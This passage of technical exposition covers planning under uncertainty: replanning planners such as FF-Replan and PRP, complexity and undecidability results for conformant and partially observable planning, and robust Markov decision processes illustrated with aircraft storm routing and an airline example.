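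FF-Replan was not an official entry in the 2006 competition. *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (Bonet and Givan, 2006) lists four teams, and Givan was one of FF-Replan's inventors. When Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems, it succeeded in about 77% of attempts, compared with about 54% for the official winner, FPG.

Yoon and colleagues did not take this as proof that probabilities are unnecessary. They found that the new exploding blocks were much less dangerous than the old ones, and that many Tireworld problems needed no careful choice of route. Replanning could also waste actions. In Blocksworld, the replanner averaged 73 actions in its successful attempts, while a planner called FOALP solved every problem and averaged 37.

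*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) defined "probabilistically interesting" problems, on which replanning loses something essential. According to the summary in the blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), these problems must have more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which path it takes. There must also be a dead end that one choice makes more likely than another, even though both choices can still lead to the goal. A cliff that no sensible route goes near doesn't count, because even a planner that ignores probabilities has no reason to approach it.

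Their simplest example is a climber stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down alone is quicker, but ends in a fatal fall with probability 0.4.

A replanner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action treats climbing down as certain to succeed. It chooses to climb because that plan is shorter than waiting for the ladder. A replanner that can choose any outcome does the same if it minimizes the number of steps. Both reach the ground alive 60% of the time, and replanning can't help after a fall because the fall is fatal. Waiting for the ladder would raise the survival rate to 100%.

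A small change fixes this case. If each outcome has a weight of −ln p, where p is its probability, the plan with the lowest total weight follows the most likely path. A successful climb then has a weight of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and calling for help has a weight of −ln 1, or 0, so the planner calls for help.

The same change can fail when safety is spread over several outcomes. Suppose exactly one of ten passers-by will bring the ladder, each with probability 0.1. Help is still certain, but the planner treats it as ten separate outcomes, each with a cost of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Climbing has a cost of only 0.51, so the planner chooses it, and the climber again faces a 40% chance of death. Calling is safe because the ten probabilities add up to 1, but a planner that searches for one good path never adds them.

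### Making the mistakes before setting out

A planner can also do its replanning in advance. PRP, which Christian Muise, Sheila McIlraith and Christopher Beck published in 2012, looks for strong cyclic plans in problems where the agent can see the full state but cannot be sure what its actions will do. Like the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan, it starts by finding a plan that works if the planner can choose the outcomes. It then makes a plan for each outcome that plan doesn't cover, and continues until every outcome has a response.

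PRP works backwards through each plan to find which facts the plan needs, and saves those instead of every complete state. One response can then apply to many states. For example, two situations that differ only in the colour of the car can share a response if the colour affects nothing.

When PRP finds a dead end, it rules out the action that could lead there and searches again. In the roof example, it may first choose climbing, then find that the climber might fall and that no plan reaches the goal after a fall. It then rules out climbing and finds the plan to call for help. FF-Replan could detect this danger only after the climber had fallen.

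PRP requires a list of possible outcomes but not their probabilities, so it would forbid the climb even if the chance of falling were one in a million and help took a week. In the first version of Tireworld, no strong cyclic plan exists, because a tyre can go flat before the car reaches the first spare. A planner then has to compare risks, which requires probabilities.

### After 2006

The 2008 winner, Robust-FF, did part of its replanning before acting. It made a plan using simplified actions, simulated the actions with their uncertain outcomes, and added plans for likely states that the first plan didn't cover. It stopped planning when the chance of reaching a state without a plan fell below a chosen limit. Schmalz notes in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that such planners find a solution quickly and can improve it with more time, but cannot guarantee that it is the best one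 or will reach the goal.

By 2011, planners that reasoned about probabilities had overtaken replanners. Prost, by Thomas Keller and Patrick Eyerich, won the track for fully observable problems that year and again in 2014, and a descendant won in 2018. Prost uses Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many possible futures, drawing outcomes at random according to their probabilities, and runs more simulations of actions that have done well so far. An action that often leads to disaster gets a low average score, even if its most likely outcome is excellent.

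But the problems had also changed. The organizers chose ones where probabilities mattered more, and in 2011 they introduced a new language for describing them. Planners now collected rewards over a fixed number of steps, often while events outside their control occurred. The new problems suited FF-Replan's rivals better than the 2004 problems had. The results show that reasoning about uncertainty helps on problems that require it, but not how common such problems are outside competitions.

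Prost also kept two ideas from the replanners, planning again from the current state before every action and getting its first estimates from a simplified problem with only the most likely outcomes. The 2023 competition did not repeat the 2004 comparison, because it combined planning with reinforcement learning and included continuous quantities that FF cannot represent.

### When reacting can replace margin

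Irreversible failures harm a long operation far more than recoverable ones. If each step fails a quarter of the time and the agent can try again, the operation needs about a third more attempts but still finishes. If each step has a 1% chance of an irreversible failure, an operation of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time. Replanning handles recoverable failures with almost no preparation. To deal with irreversible ones, the agent has to act before the failure, by choosing different steps or bringing something like a spare tyre.

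This suggests keeping margin mainly where mistakes are irreversible. Yoon and colleagues tried a simple version of the idea. Before each action, their program simulated every available action several times, using FF-Replan to choose the later actions, and compared the results. Looking one step ahead this way clearly improved results on the 2006 exploding blocks. It required more computation at each step, but it didn't require a plan for every possible future.

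The agent must also have enough time to compute a new plan. In the competition, the blocks stayed where they were while FF-Replan computed, but a car in traffic keeps moving, which is one reason to prepare branches in advance. *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, lists processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends as the drawbacks of replanning. Its example is a rover with limited energy and a fixed period for some of its work. If a wheel slips and the rover reaches a rock after the observation period has ended, even a perfect new plan comes too late for that observation.

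Within these limits, replanning can handle some events that the planner never considered. If a stranger moves a block, FF-Replan can plan again from the new arrangement without having assigned a probability to the move, whereas a contingent plan might have no branch for it. But the replanner must be able to recognize the new state, and its model of its own actions must still be correct. FF-Replan stores the action it chose in each state, so if an action fails and leaves the state unchanged, the program repeats it. Repeating it helps if the action can eventually succeed, as with a slow boarding process, but not if a door is jammed.

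## How hard it is to compute a guaranteed plan

Several of the planners described so far ran out of time or memory on problems that look small. Conformant Graphplan slowed down badly with seven packages, and T0 ran out of memory on a sorting network with ten inputs. The program's design may cause such failures, or the problem may be too hard for any program. Computational complexity theory helps to tell these explanations apart because its results cover every possible algorithm.

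### One language, six kinds of problem

*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) compares different kinds of planning using one language, varying only the uncertainty and the sensing. A state assigns true or false to each of n variables. One formula describes the possible starting states and another describes the goal. Each action has a precondition and effects that can depend on the current state. A deterministic action has one possible result in each state, while a nondeterministic action may have several. A list gives the variables that the agent can observe. The planner has to decide whether any plan is certain to reach the goal, including plans that repeat an action until it works.

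The answers involve four complexity classes, each a set of problems that a computer can solve within a certain limit. In these limits, m is the length of the problem's description and k is a constant.

| Class | Limit |
|---|---|
| PSPACE | memory of mᵏ |
| EXP | time of 2^(mᵏ) |
| EXPSPACE | memory of 2^(mᵏ) |
| 2-EXP | time of 2^(2^(mᵏ)) |

Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and an efficient translation exists from every other problem in the class to this one. Complete problems are therefore the hardest in their class. When there are several possible starting states, deciding whether a guaranteed plan exists is complete for these classes:

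| What the agent can observe | Deterministic actions | Nondeterministic actions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Some variables | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

With one known starting state, the whole deterministic column drops to PSPACE, the class of classical planning.

Deciding whether a guaranteed plan exists is harder with some sensing than with none. An agent can ignore its sensors, so every conformant plan still works, and sensing lets it succeed at more tasks, as with the eggs in the omelette problem. But to show that no plan exists, the planner has to rule out all the branching plans as well as the fixed sequences.

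### Four billion sets from five variables

Part of the difficulty comes from the number of belief states, which are sets of possible states. With n Boolean variables there are 2ⁿ states and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) belief states. Five variables give 32 states and about 4.3 billion belief states. Ten variables give 1,024 states and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ belief states.

These numbers also limit how long a plan has to be. Haslum and Jonsson point out in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* that a conformant plan never needs to return to an earlier belief state, because the agent could skip the steps in between. So if a plan exists, one exists with at most 2^(2ⁿ) steps. To check such a plan, a program has to remember only the current belief state and the number of steps so far, which takes exponential memory. Searching for the plan takes more memory, but still an exponential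 amount, so the problem is in EXPSPACE.

Branching adds a different difficulty, called alternation. The planner's choices (the OR nodes of a contingent search) alternate with results it cannot choose (the AND nodes), as in a game against an opponent. Alternation within polynomial memory is exactly as powerful as exponential time, so it raises planning with full observation from PSPACE to EXP. Similarly, it raises planning with partial observation from EXPSPACE to 2-EXP.

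The bomb puzzle with a detector has partial observation but no nondeterministic actions. The detector's readings only divide up the states that were possible at the start. For example, a reading may narrow {1, 2, 3} to either {1} or {2, 3}. The total number of possible states across all branches therefore never grows. Rintanen uses this to show that such problems are in EXPSPACE.

### One watched cell in a million

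By translating any computation that uses exponential memory into a conformant planning problem, Rintanen proves that no algorithm can avoid these enormous amounts of time and memory in the worst case. The proof uses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time.

A planning problem can have separate variables for each cell of a short tape, but with an exponentially long tape, its description would also be exponentially long. Rintanen's problem therefore tracks only one cell, the watched cell. The problem's variables record that cell's position and symbol, the head's position and the machine's internal state. Twenty yes-or-no variables can record a position on a tape of a million cells. Any cell could be the watched one, and the agent cannot find out which.

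Each action carries out one step of the machine for one particular symbol. The action for a 1, for example, has the precondition that the head is not on the watched cell or the watched cell contains a 1. Suppose a plan uses this action when the cell under the head contains a 0. If the agent started in the state where that cell is the watched one, the precondition fails and so does the plan. If another cell is the watched one, the precondition still holds. A conformant plan must work from every starting state, so it has to use the correct symbol at every step.

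If an auditor will check one page of a million-page ledger without saying which, only a ledger without errors is certain to pass. The plan likewise has to be a correct record of the whole computation, and it reaches the goal only if the machine accepts its input. So deciding whether a plan exists is at least as hard as predicting the result of any computation that uses exponential memory. For the 2-EXP result, Rintanen adds nondeterministic actions and lets the agent observe the machine's internal state, the last symbol written and the head's last move, so that the plan can branch.

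The uncertainty in this proof is artificial because one hidden fact can ruin any step of the plan, and no action makes that fact matter less. In the bomb puzzle, by contrast, each dunk permanently deals with one possibility.

### Why 90% can be harder than certainty

Many tasks have no plan that is certain to work. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, therefore asked only for a plan that succeeds with at least a given probability. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that this problem is undecidable if plans can have any length and the required probability is strictly between 0 and 1. This means that no algorithm can always tell whether a good enough plan exists.

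To find a plan whose probability of success meets a threshold, a program can try every plan with one action, then every plan with two, and so on. If such a plan exists, the program will eventually find it. If none exists, the search never ends, because a longer plan might still do better. When the plan must be certain to succeed, the program can stop after checking plans of up to 2^(2ⁿ) steps. That limit exists because only the set of possible states matters, and there are finitely many sets. With a threshold, the exact probabilities matter too, and there are infinitely many probability distributions.

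The proof treats a plan without sensing as a string of symbols read by a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that moves at random between a finite number of states as it reads. Each symbol stands for an action, and the accepting states stand for the goal. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, shows that the problem is already undecidable with seven states, four actions and a threshold of 1/7 for the probability of reaching the goal.

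Rote's proof starts from the Post correspondence problem, which is undecidable even with five pairs of words. The problem is to choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first words joined in order match the second words joined in order. With the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), for example, using each pair once in that order gives "aba" both times. Rote writes the words as decimal digits and designs the actions so that the probabilities encode the two growing strings as numbers. The plan's chance of success is above the threshold if the strings match and below it if they don't. A program that could always determine whether a plan above the threshold exists would therefore solve Post's problem.

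This result matters less when an operation has a deadline, because a limit on the number of steps leaves only finitely many plans, and a program can in principle check them all. But the result shows how hard it can be to quantify the trade-off between efficiency and safety. Rintanen remarks, without proof, that plan existence also becomes undecidable if the plan must be certain to succeed and keep its expected cost under a limit. So without a deadline, no algorithm can always compute the lowest expected cost of a guaranteed plan.

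For tasks that never end, such as patrolling a building, even the question of whether any plan is certain to succeed can be undecidable. One example is the goal of eventually reaching a safe set of states and then staying there forever. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) lists this problem as undecidable if the agent has unlimited memory, but EXP-complete if its memory is finite. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, found algorithms for some of these problems in which the agent is certain to eventually regain full information about the state.

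### Deadlines and divided information

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied planning with a fixed number of steps in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). Their input lists every state separately, and the problem is to decide whether some policy earns at least a given average reward. This problem is P-complete with full observation, NP-complete with no observation and PSPACE-complete with partial observation. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most mᵏ steps for an input of length m and some constant k. NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time.

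These classes are lower than Rintanen's partly because the descriptions are longer. Twenty yes-or-no variables can describe about a million states, so time that is polynomial in the number of states may be exponential in the number of variables. When states are described compactly by variables, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* shows that no algorithm can always compute the best policy in polynomial time, even with a limited number of steps.

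Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that, with partial observation, an agent with only polynomial time and memory during execution most likely cannot follow an optimal policy, no matter how much computation was done in advance. The best action can depend on everything the agent has observed, and a table with an entry for every possible history would be exponentially large. Preparing branches in advance, as PRP does, therefore cannot always replace computation during execution.

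Each commander in Clausewitz's army also sees a different part of the battlefield. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, shows that planning for two agents who share a reward but receive separate observations is NEXP-complete, even when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. This holds even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the complete state. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas nobody has proved this for the PSPACE-complete problem with one agent.

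In the proof, two agents have to tile a huge board so that adjacent tiles match. Each agent privately receives one location and names the tile that goes there. They lose points if they name different tiles for the same location or mismatched tiles for adjacent locations. Neither knows the other's location, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they agreed beforehand on a tiling of the whole board.

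Communication makes the problem much easier. Bernstein and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm for agents that share their information at every step, even if it takes one step to arrive. Another algorithm lets agents share only every K steps, but the number of states it must consider grows doubly exponentially with K. AIhub's *making optimal decisions without having all the cards in hand* (2025) describes how Rhoban, a team from Bordeaux, won a gold medal at the 2023 RoboCup by solving small Markov decision processes exactly, an approach that relied on the robots sharing information.

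### When the observations are good enough

Typical planning problems may be easier than the worst case. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, yet FF-Replan won the first probabilistic competition by giving simplified problems to a classical planner. Haslum and Jonsson found several restrictions that reduce the complexity of conformant planning from EXPSPACE to PSPACE. One is a polynomial limit on the plan's length. Another requires every action to be deterministic and to have the same effects in every state where the agent can use it. The bomb puzzle meets this condition because dunking a package leaves it safe whatever it contained.

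In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) noticed that one of the classic hardness proofs for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) uses an agent that observes nothing about the hidden state. They therefore studied agents whose observations are always somewhat informative. Their condition, observability, requires that for any two beliefs b and b′, which are probability distributions over states, the distance between the predicted distributions of the next observation is at least γ times the distance between b and b′. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2.

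Under this condition, old observations matter less over time. If the agent starts from a uniform belief instead of the correct one, its expected error after t steps is at most S(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ, where S is the number of states. The planner can therefore choose actions using only recent observations, and planning takes quasipolynomial time, which grows roughly like K^(log K) for a problem of size K. With K = 1,000 and a base-2 logarithm, K^(log K) is about 10³⁰, while 2ᴷ is about 10³⁰¹.

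That is a large improvement in theory, but it may not help much in practice. For the sensor that is right half the time and a problem with 1,000 states, the error bound takes 179 steps to fall below 0.01. With two actions and 1,000 possible readings at each step, there are about 10⁵⁹¹ histories of that length. A real agent may need far fewer steps, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Golowich and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems require exponential time, is true.

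Observability also requires more than being able to tell any two states apart. Suppose there are two hidden switches, and each reading reveals the setting of one, chosen at random. Each of the four combinations produces a different distribution of readings. But the belief that the switches match, with both on or both off equally likely, predicts the same distribution as the belief that they differ, with either one equally likely to be on, so γ is 0.

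Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, use a weaker condition that this sensor does meet. Decodability requires that the agent can guess the state from a single observation and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. With two switches, the agent can read one and guess the other at random, so ρ is 1/2. If it makes a new guess after every observation, the probability that seven guesses in a row are wrong is 1/128. The agent does not know which guesses were right, but Dobson and colleagues' algorithm tracks the probability that the last correct guess came one step ago, two steps ago and so on. It uses these probabilities and the recent observations to approximate the current belief closely enough to plan.

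For any fixed ρ, this also takes quasipolynomial time. Finding the best γ for a given sensor is NP-hard, but a computer can find the best ρ in polynomial time, so users can check fairly easily how well their own problem meets the condition.

More switches make the running-time guarantee much weaker. With 20 switches and a sensor that reveals one at random, even the best guessing method is only assured a 1 in 524,288 chance of being right. The exponent in the running time is proportional to 1/ρ, so the guarantee is then useless. Clausewitz's general, who gets reports about one small part of a large battlefield at a time, would face much the same problem. Both theorems also guarantee only a nearly optimal average reward over a fixed number of steps, so the plan may still fail in some cases.

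### What a better planner can change

Faster computers alone help very little, because the number of belief states grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Going from five variables to six increases it from 2³² to 2⁶⁴. A program that examined every belief state would need a computer 4.3 billion times as fast to finish in the same time.

Good planners avoid listing belief states, as T0 does on problems of small width, and a more intelligent planner would presumably find more ways to do so. But the theorems apply to every algorithm, so no shortcut works on all problems. For the classes from EXP upwards, this does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

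An intelligent planner can also change the problem. Rintanen notes that designers can sometimes modify an application, as in manufacturing, so that success can be guaranteed. Golowich and colleagues point out that people can often add or improve sensors even when they cannot change how a system behaves. This is harder against an opponent who is trying to hide information, but the same theorems apply to the opponent's planning. They limit how close any planner can come to the best possible plan, not how much better one planner can be than another.

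### What approximate planners give up

Most practical planners for partial observation only approximate the best plan. Golowich and colleagues report that almost all planning algorithms either can take exponential time or are not guaranteed to come close to the best plan. Many algorithms without that guarantee still work well in experiments.

One common approach divides the possible beliefs into a grid and plans only for the points on it. If probabilities go up in steps of 0.1, the grid has 66 points for three states, 92,378 for ten and about 20 million for twenty. A finer grid gives a better approximation but has more points.

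Another approach is to consider only memoryless policies, which choose each action from the latest observation alone. These are short enough to write down, but they can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, and finding the best memoryless one is still NP-hard. In the package puzzle, the detector stays silent if package 1 is harmless and again if package 2 is harmless. If the silence doesn't indicate which package was tested, an agent with a memoryless policy has to respond the same way both times, so it can't test package 2 after the first silence and dunk package 3 after the second.

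Even calculating how good a policy is can be hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that computing the exact expected reward of a small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Planners such as Prost avoid this calculation by running simulations. With 10,000 independent runs, the estimated success rate is usually within one percentage point of the true rate under the model. But a policy that leads to disaster once in a million runs has a 99% chance of completing all 10,000 without one, so simulations are poor evidence that a plan avoids rare disasters.

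## Robust Markov decision processes and aircraft routing around storms

In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warn that the best policy for a Markov decision process can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of these are often far from accurate. A planner can therefore compute the best policy for its estimates exactly and still choose badly. A robust Markov decision process guards against this with an uncertainty set, as Clausewitz's traveller did, but applies it to a series of choices.

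Nilim and El Ghaoui worked with Vu Duong of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, to try this on flights past thunderstorms. Their paper, *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, attributes about 80% of air traffic delay in the United States in June 2000 and June 2001 to weather. Dispatchers and controllers had to choose routes three to four hours ahead, and the best storm forecast available detected 28% of storms and had a false alarm rate of 75%. The Federal Aviation Administration wanted a detection rate of at least 80% and a false alarm rate of at most 20%.

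### Flying towards the storm

In the simulation, an aircraft has 360 nautical miles to fly at 480 nautical miles an hour, so the direct flight takes 45 minutes. A zone that may contain a storm lies across its path, 160 miles from the start. The zone is 8 miles deep and 384 miles long. The usual practice was to treat such a zone as a solid obstacle. Flying around it adds 51.5%, or about 23 minutes, to the flight.

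Nilim and colleagues treated the flight as a Markov decision process instead. The state consists of the aircraft's position and whether there is a storm in the zone. Every 15 minutes the aircraft gets a weather update and chooses the next point to fly to. The pilot knows for certain the weather anywhere within 15 minutes' flight, but the zone is 20 minutes away at the start. A storm lasts into the next 15-minute period with probability 0.8, and a clear zone develops one with probability 0.25. If these probabilities are exactly right, the best policy has an expected delay of 8.02%, less than four minutes. Under this policy, the aircraft takes a more direct route and goes around the zone only if there is actually a storm.

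The probabilities came from counts in which a storm had persisted in 80 of 100 cases and developed in 25 of 100. The robust version of the program allows any probabilities that make these counts reasonably likely. For the 80 in 100, an ordinary 95% likelihood interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.87. The program chooses the policy with the lowest expected delay under the worst of the allowed probabilities.

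When the probabilities were uncertain, the nominal policy's delay rose to at least 25.1%, or more than 11 minutes. Nilim and colleagues report that the robust policy had "almost 10% less delay". They probably mean percentage points, because they also describe the difference between 51.5% and 8.02% as about 43% less delay. If so, the robust policy's delay was about 15%, or seven minutes.

Both policies did much better than the usual practice of avoiding the zone altogether, mainly because they used the weather updates. The robust policy was also less cautious than this practice, which protects against every possible storm probability but takes 23 extra minutes even when the sky is clear.

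Nilim and colleagues don't report the robust policy's delay when 0.8 and 0.25 are exactly right, so the delay that robustness adds in that case is unknown, except that it is zero when the uncertainty set contains only the nominal model. They also don't explain which wrong probabilities they used for the delays under uncertainty. They simulated one aircraft and one zone, and assumed that storms do not move or grow. The uncertainty set therefore excludes a storm that drifts into a supposedly clear area, however wide the range of probabilities.

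The robust program took 8.32 seconds to run, and the nominal one took 3.83 seconds. Adding storms increases the computation much more, because each one doubles the number of possible weather situations. Nilim and colleagues regard about ten storms as the practical limit.

### Two steps of robust value iteration

The objective of a robust Markov decision process is to find

max over π of (min over P in the uncertainty set of R(π, P)),

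where π is a policy, P is a complete set of transition probabilities and R is the expected total reward. Rewards further in the future usually count for less. With a discount factor γ, a reward received t steps from now counts γᵗ times its full value, so at γ = 0.9 an income of 1 per step forever is worth 10.

Trying every policy against every model would take far too long. If the worst probabilities can be chosen separately for each state and action, a planner can instead use the robust Bellman equation:

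v(s) = maxₐ minₚ Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

Here v(s) is the guaranteed value of starting in state s, r is the immediate reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For each action a, the planner finds the worst distribution p that the uncertainty set allows for that state and action. It then picks the action with the best worst case. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same except that it has no minimum. Robust value iteration starts with a guess for v, such as zero everywhere, and repeatedly puts the latest values into the right-hand side to get better ones.

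Suppose an airline flies one route every day. Flying direct earns 10, but a storm may strand the aircraft. A detour earns 7.5 and is always safe. A stranded aircraft earns nothing until it returns to service. The airline estimates that a direct flight strands the aircraft with probability 0.2, but the true probability could be between 0.1 and 0.3. It also estimates that a stranded aircraft returns to service the next day with probability 0.6, but the true probability could be between 0.3 and 0.9. The discount factor is 0.9 per day.

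| Step | Fly direct, worst case | Take the detour | Value in service | Value stranded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) = 16.3 | 7.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 16.5 | 16.5 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7 |

With one day left, being stranded afterwards doesn't matter, so the airline flies direct. With two days left, a stranded aircraft would lose the second day's income, and in the worst case this is likely enough to make the detour better. Under the nominal model, flying direct would still be better, at 10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 17.2.

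If the airline keeps operating forever, the iteration settles on the detour:

| Policy | Value under the nominal model | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always fly direct | 78.0 | 57.8 |
| Always take the detour | 75.0 | 75.0 |

The detour lowers the nominal value by 3.0, about 4%, and raises the guaranteed value by 17.2. It is worthwhile here because stranded days can follow one another, so small errors in two probabilities combine into a large loss.

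Each step of the iteration multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, γ. A bound in Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) implies that 70 steps are enough to bring the airline's values within 0.1 of the correct ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 922 steps. Looking further ahead therefore takes more computation, as it does in ordinary Markov decision processes.

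### Why separate worst cases are easier

The method relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state, or for each state and action. It is called rectangularity because in a rectangle, any permitted horizontal position can go with any permitted vertical one. The airline's uncertainty set is a rectangle whose sides are the ranges for the chance of getting stranded and the chance of returning to service.

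Researchers often describe the worst case as the choice of an imaginary adversary. Under rectangularity, the adversary makes one choice in each state, as the planner does. For a fixed policy, finding the worst model is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary picks the probabilities to minimize the reward. The worst choices in each state together form the worst model, because no choice in one state rules out a choice in another.

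When the adversary can also choose separately for each action, the planner never needs to randomize, and the best guarantee is the same whether the planner or the adversary commits first. If one choice by the adversary affects several actions in the same state, the planner may have to choose among them at random, because the adversary could exploit a predictable choice. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the best policy chooses an action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, even though every number in the problem is simple.

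The planner must still compute the inner minimum for every state and action at every step. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui reduce this problem, for likelihood sets, to a search for a single number, which a program can find by repeatedly halving an interval. This multiplies the computation of ordinary planning by only a logarithmic factor. If the set is a list of K scenarios for each state and action, the computation grows by a factor of K.

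Another method, policy iteration, alternates between finding the worst model for the current policy and improving the policy. A recent proof shows that, for a fixed discount factor, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, whatever the size of the rewards or the precision of the probabilities. The proof covers every closed uncertainty set that is rectangular in states and actions, whereas earlier proofs covered only sets that put a separate limit on the error in each probability. It assumes that a separate program can find the worst model for a fixed policy, so the total running time also depends on the shape of the set.

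These methods need a list of states. Robots that move continuously have far too many, and their designers usually train neural networks instead.

### Storms that are both frequent and long

Treating the worst cases separately can combine problems that never occur together. Suppose the airline's summer storms are frequent but short, while its winter storms are rare but long:

| Season | Chance that a direct flight strands the aircraft | Chance of returning to service each day | Value of always flying direct |
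|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 77.1 |
| Winter | 0.1 | 0.3 | 80.4 |
| Worst case under rectangularity | 0.3 | 0.3 | 57.8 |

If the storms' true frequency and duration match one of the two seasons or lie on the straight line between them, flying direct is worth at least 77.1, more than the detour's 75. The robust planner still takes the detour, because its rectangle includes storms that are both frequent and long. This extra caution lowers both the nominal value and the true worst-case value.

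The storm-routing program has a similar weakness. It chooses the worst storm probabilities separately for each aircraft position and each possible next point. It can therefore treat a storm as more persistent when the aircraft flies towards it than when the aircraft turns away, although real storms do not respond to one aircraft's route.

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, point out that unconnected worst cases can make policies highly conservative. Nilim and El Ghaoui similarly argue that sets that give each probability its own interval can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly. They prefer likelihood sets, which account for how well each row of probabilities as a whole fits the data.

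Using a set that contains only the realistic combinations would solve this problem, but without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from work by Joel Goh and coauthors, uses a case in which the planner has no decisions to make.

A traveller moves at random between n towns and receives a reward of 1 each time he is in his home town. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road and tries to keep him away from home. The uncertainty set also requires the probabilities of all the roads into a town to add up to 1, just like those of the roads out of it. The adversary therefore can't choose the probabilities for each town independently. If it always sends the traveller from A to C, for example, it can't also send him from B to C.

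Under this rule, the average time to return home is at most n steps. The adversary does best if every return takes exactly n steps, which is possible only if some round trip visits every town once. The traveller's total reward is then 1/(1 − γⁿ), or about 2.91 for four towns with γ = 0.9. If no such trip exists, the traveller's worst-case reward is higher. So a program that could always calculate the worst-case reward could determine whether a map has a round trip through every town, which is NP-hard.

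Without the extra rule, the problem is easy. The adversary chooses the worst roads out of each town separately and, if possible, keeps the traveller going in circles away from home.

Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that makes these methods work in general. Some less cautious sets are still manageable if they have a special structure. In Goyal and Grand-Clément's factor model, the transition probabilities in every state are mixtures of a few shared patterns, and only the patterns are uncertain. If the adversary makes a pattern worse for one state, it also changes every other state that uses it. Another kind of set, known as "lightning does not strike twice", limits the number of states in which the real world can differ from the nominal model.

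### Two opposite models

Clausewitz's traveller did better when a coachman told him about the road. A planner can sometimes get this kind of information from its own experience, and an example from Grand-Clément shows how much this can help.

An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1, and the other leads to a bad state with no reward. After either state, the agent returns to the start. The agent doesn't know which of two models is true, but the true model never changes. In one model, the first action always leads to the good state, and in the other, the second action always does.

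With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knows the model reaches the good state on every second step and earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, which is 0.9/0.19, or 4.74. An agent that has to use the same rule forever can guarantee at most half of this, 2.37, by tossing a coin every time. If it prefers one action, the adversary picks the model in which that action is bad.

An agent that remembers what happened can do much better. It chooses its first action by tossing a coin and sees where that action leads. If it leads to the good state, the agent repeats it forever. Otherwise, the agent always chooses the other action from then on. It risks losing only the first reward, so its guarantee is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or 4.29.

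If the nominal model is the one in which the first action is good, robustness lowers the coin-tossing agent's performance under that model by 2.37, but the learning agent's by only 0.45. Learning removes 81% of this loss without weakening the protection.

The result depends heavily on the uncertainty set. Suppose the first action leads to the good state with any probability p from 0 to 1, and the second does so with probability 1 − p. The adversary can then choose p = 0.5, which makes both actions equally likely to lead to the good state. The agent can learn nothing useful, and every policy earns 2.37 on average. If the adversary can choose the result of each action separately, it makes both lead to the bad state, and the guarantee is zero.

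| Possible models | Best guarantee of a fixed policy | Best guarantee with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposite models | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| The two models and everything in between | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Each action good or bad, independently | 0 | 0 |

Learning can still be worthwhile when it doesn't raise the guarantee. If p is actually 0.9, the agent that commits after one observation earns 3.60 on average, while the agent that tosses a coin earns 2.37. The learning agent does better for every value of p except 0.5, where the two are equal. Their worst cases are therefore the same, and the max-min objective ranks them equally. Robust value iteration searches for a fixed policy, and here it returns the coin toss. A planner that optimizes only the worst case can thus miss improvements in all the other cases, even when they wouldn't lower the worst case.

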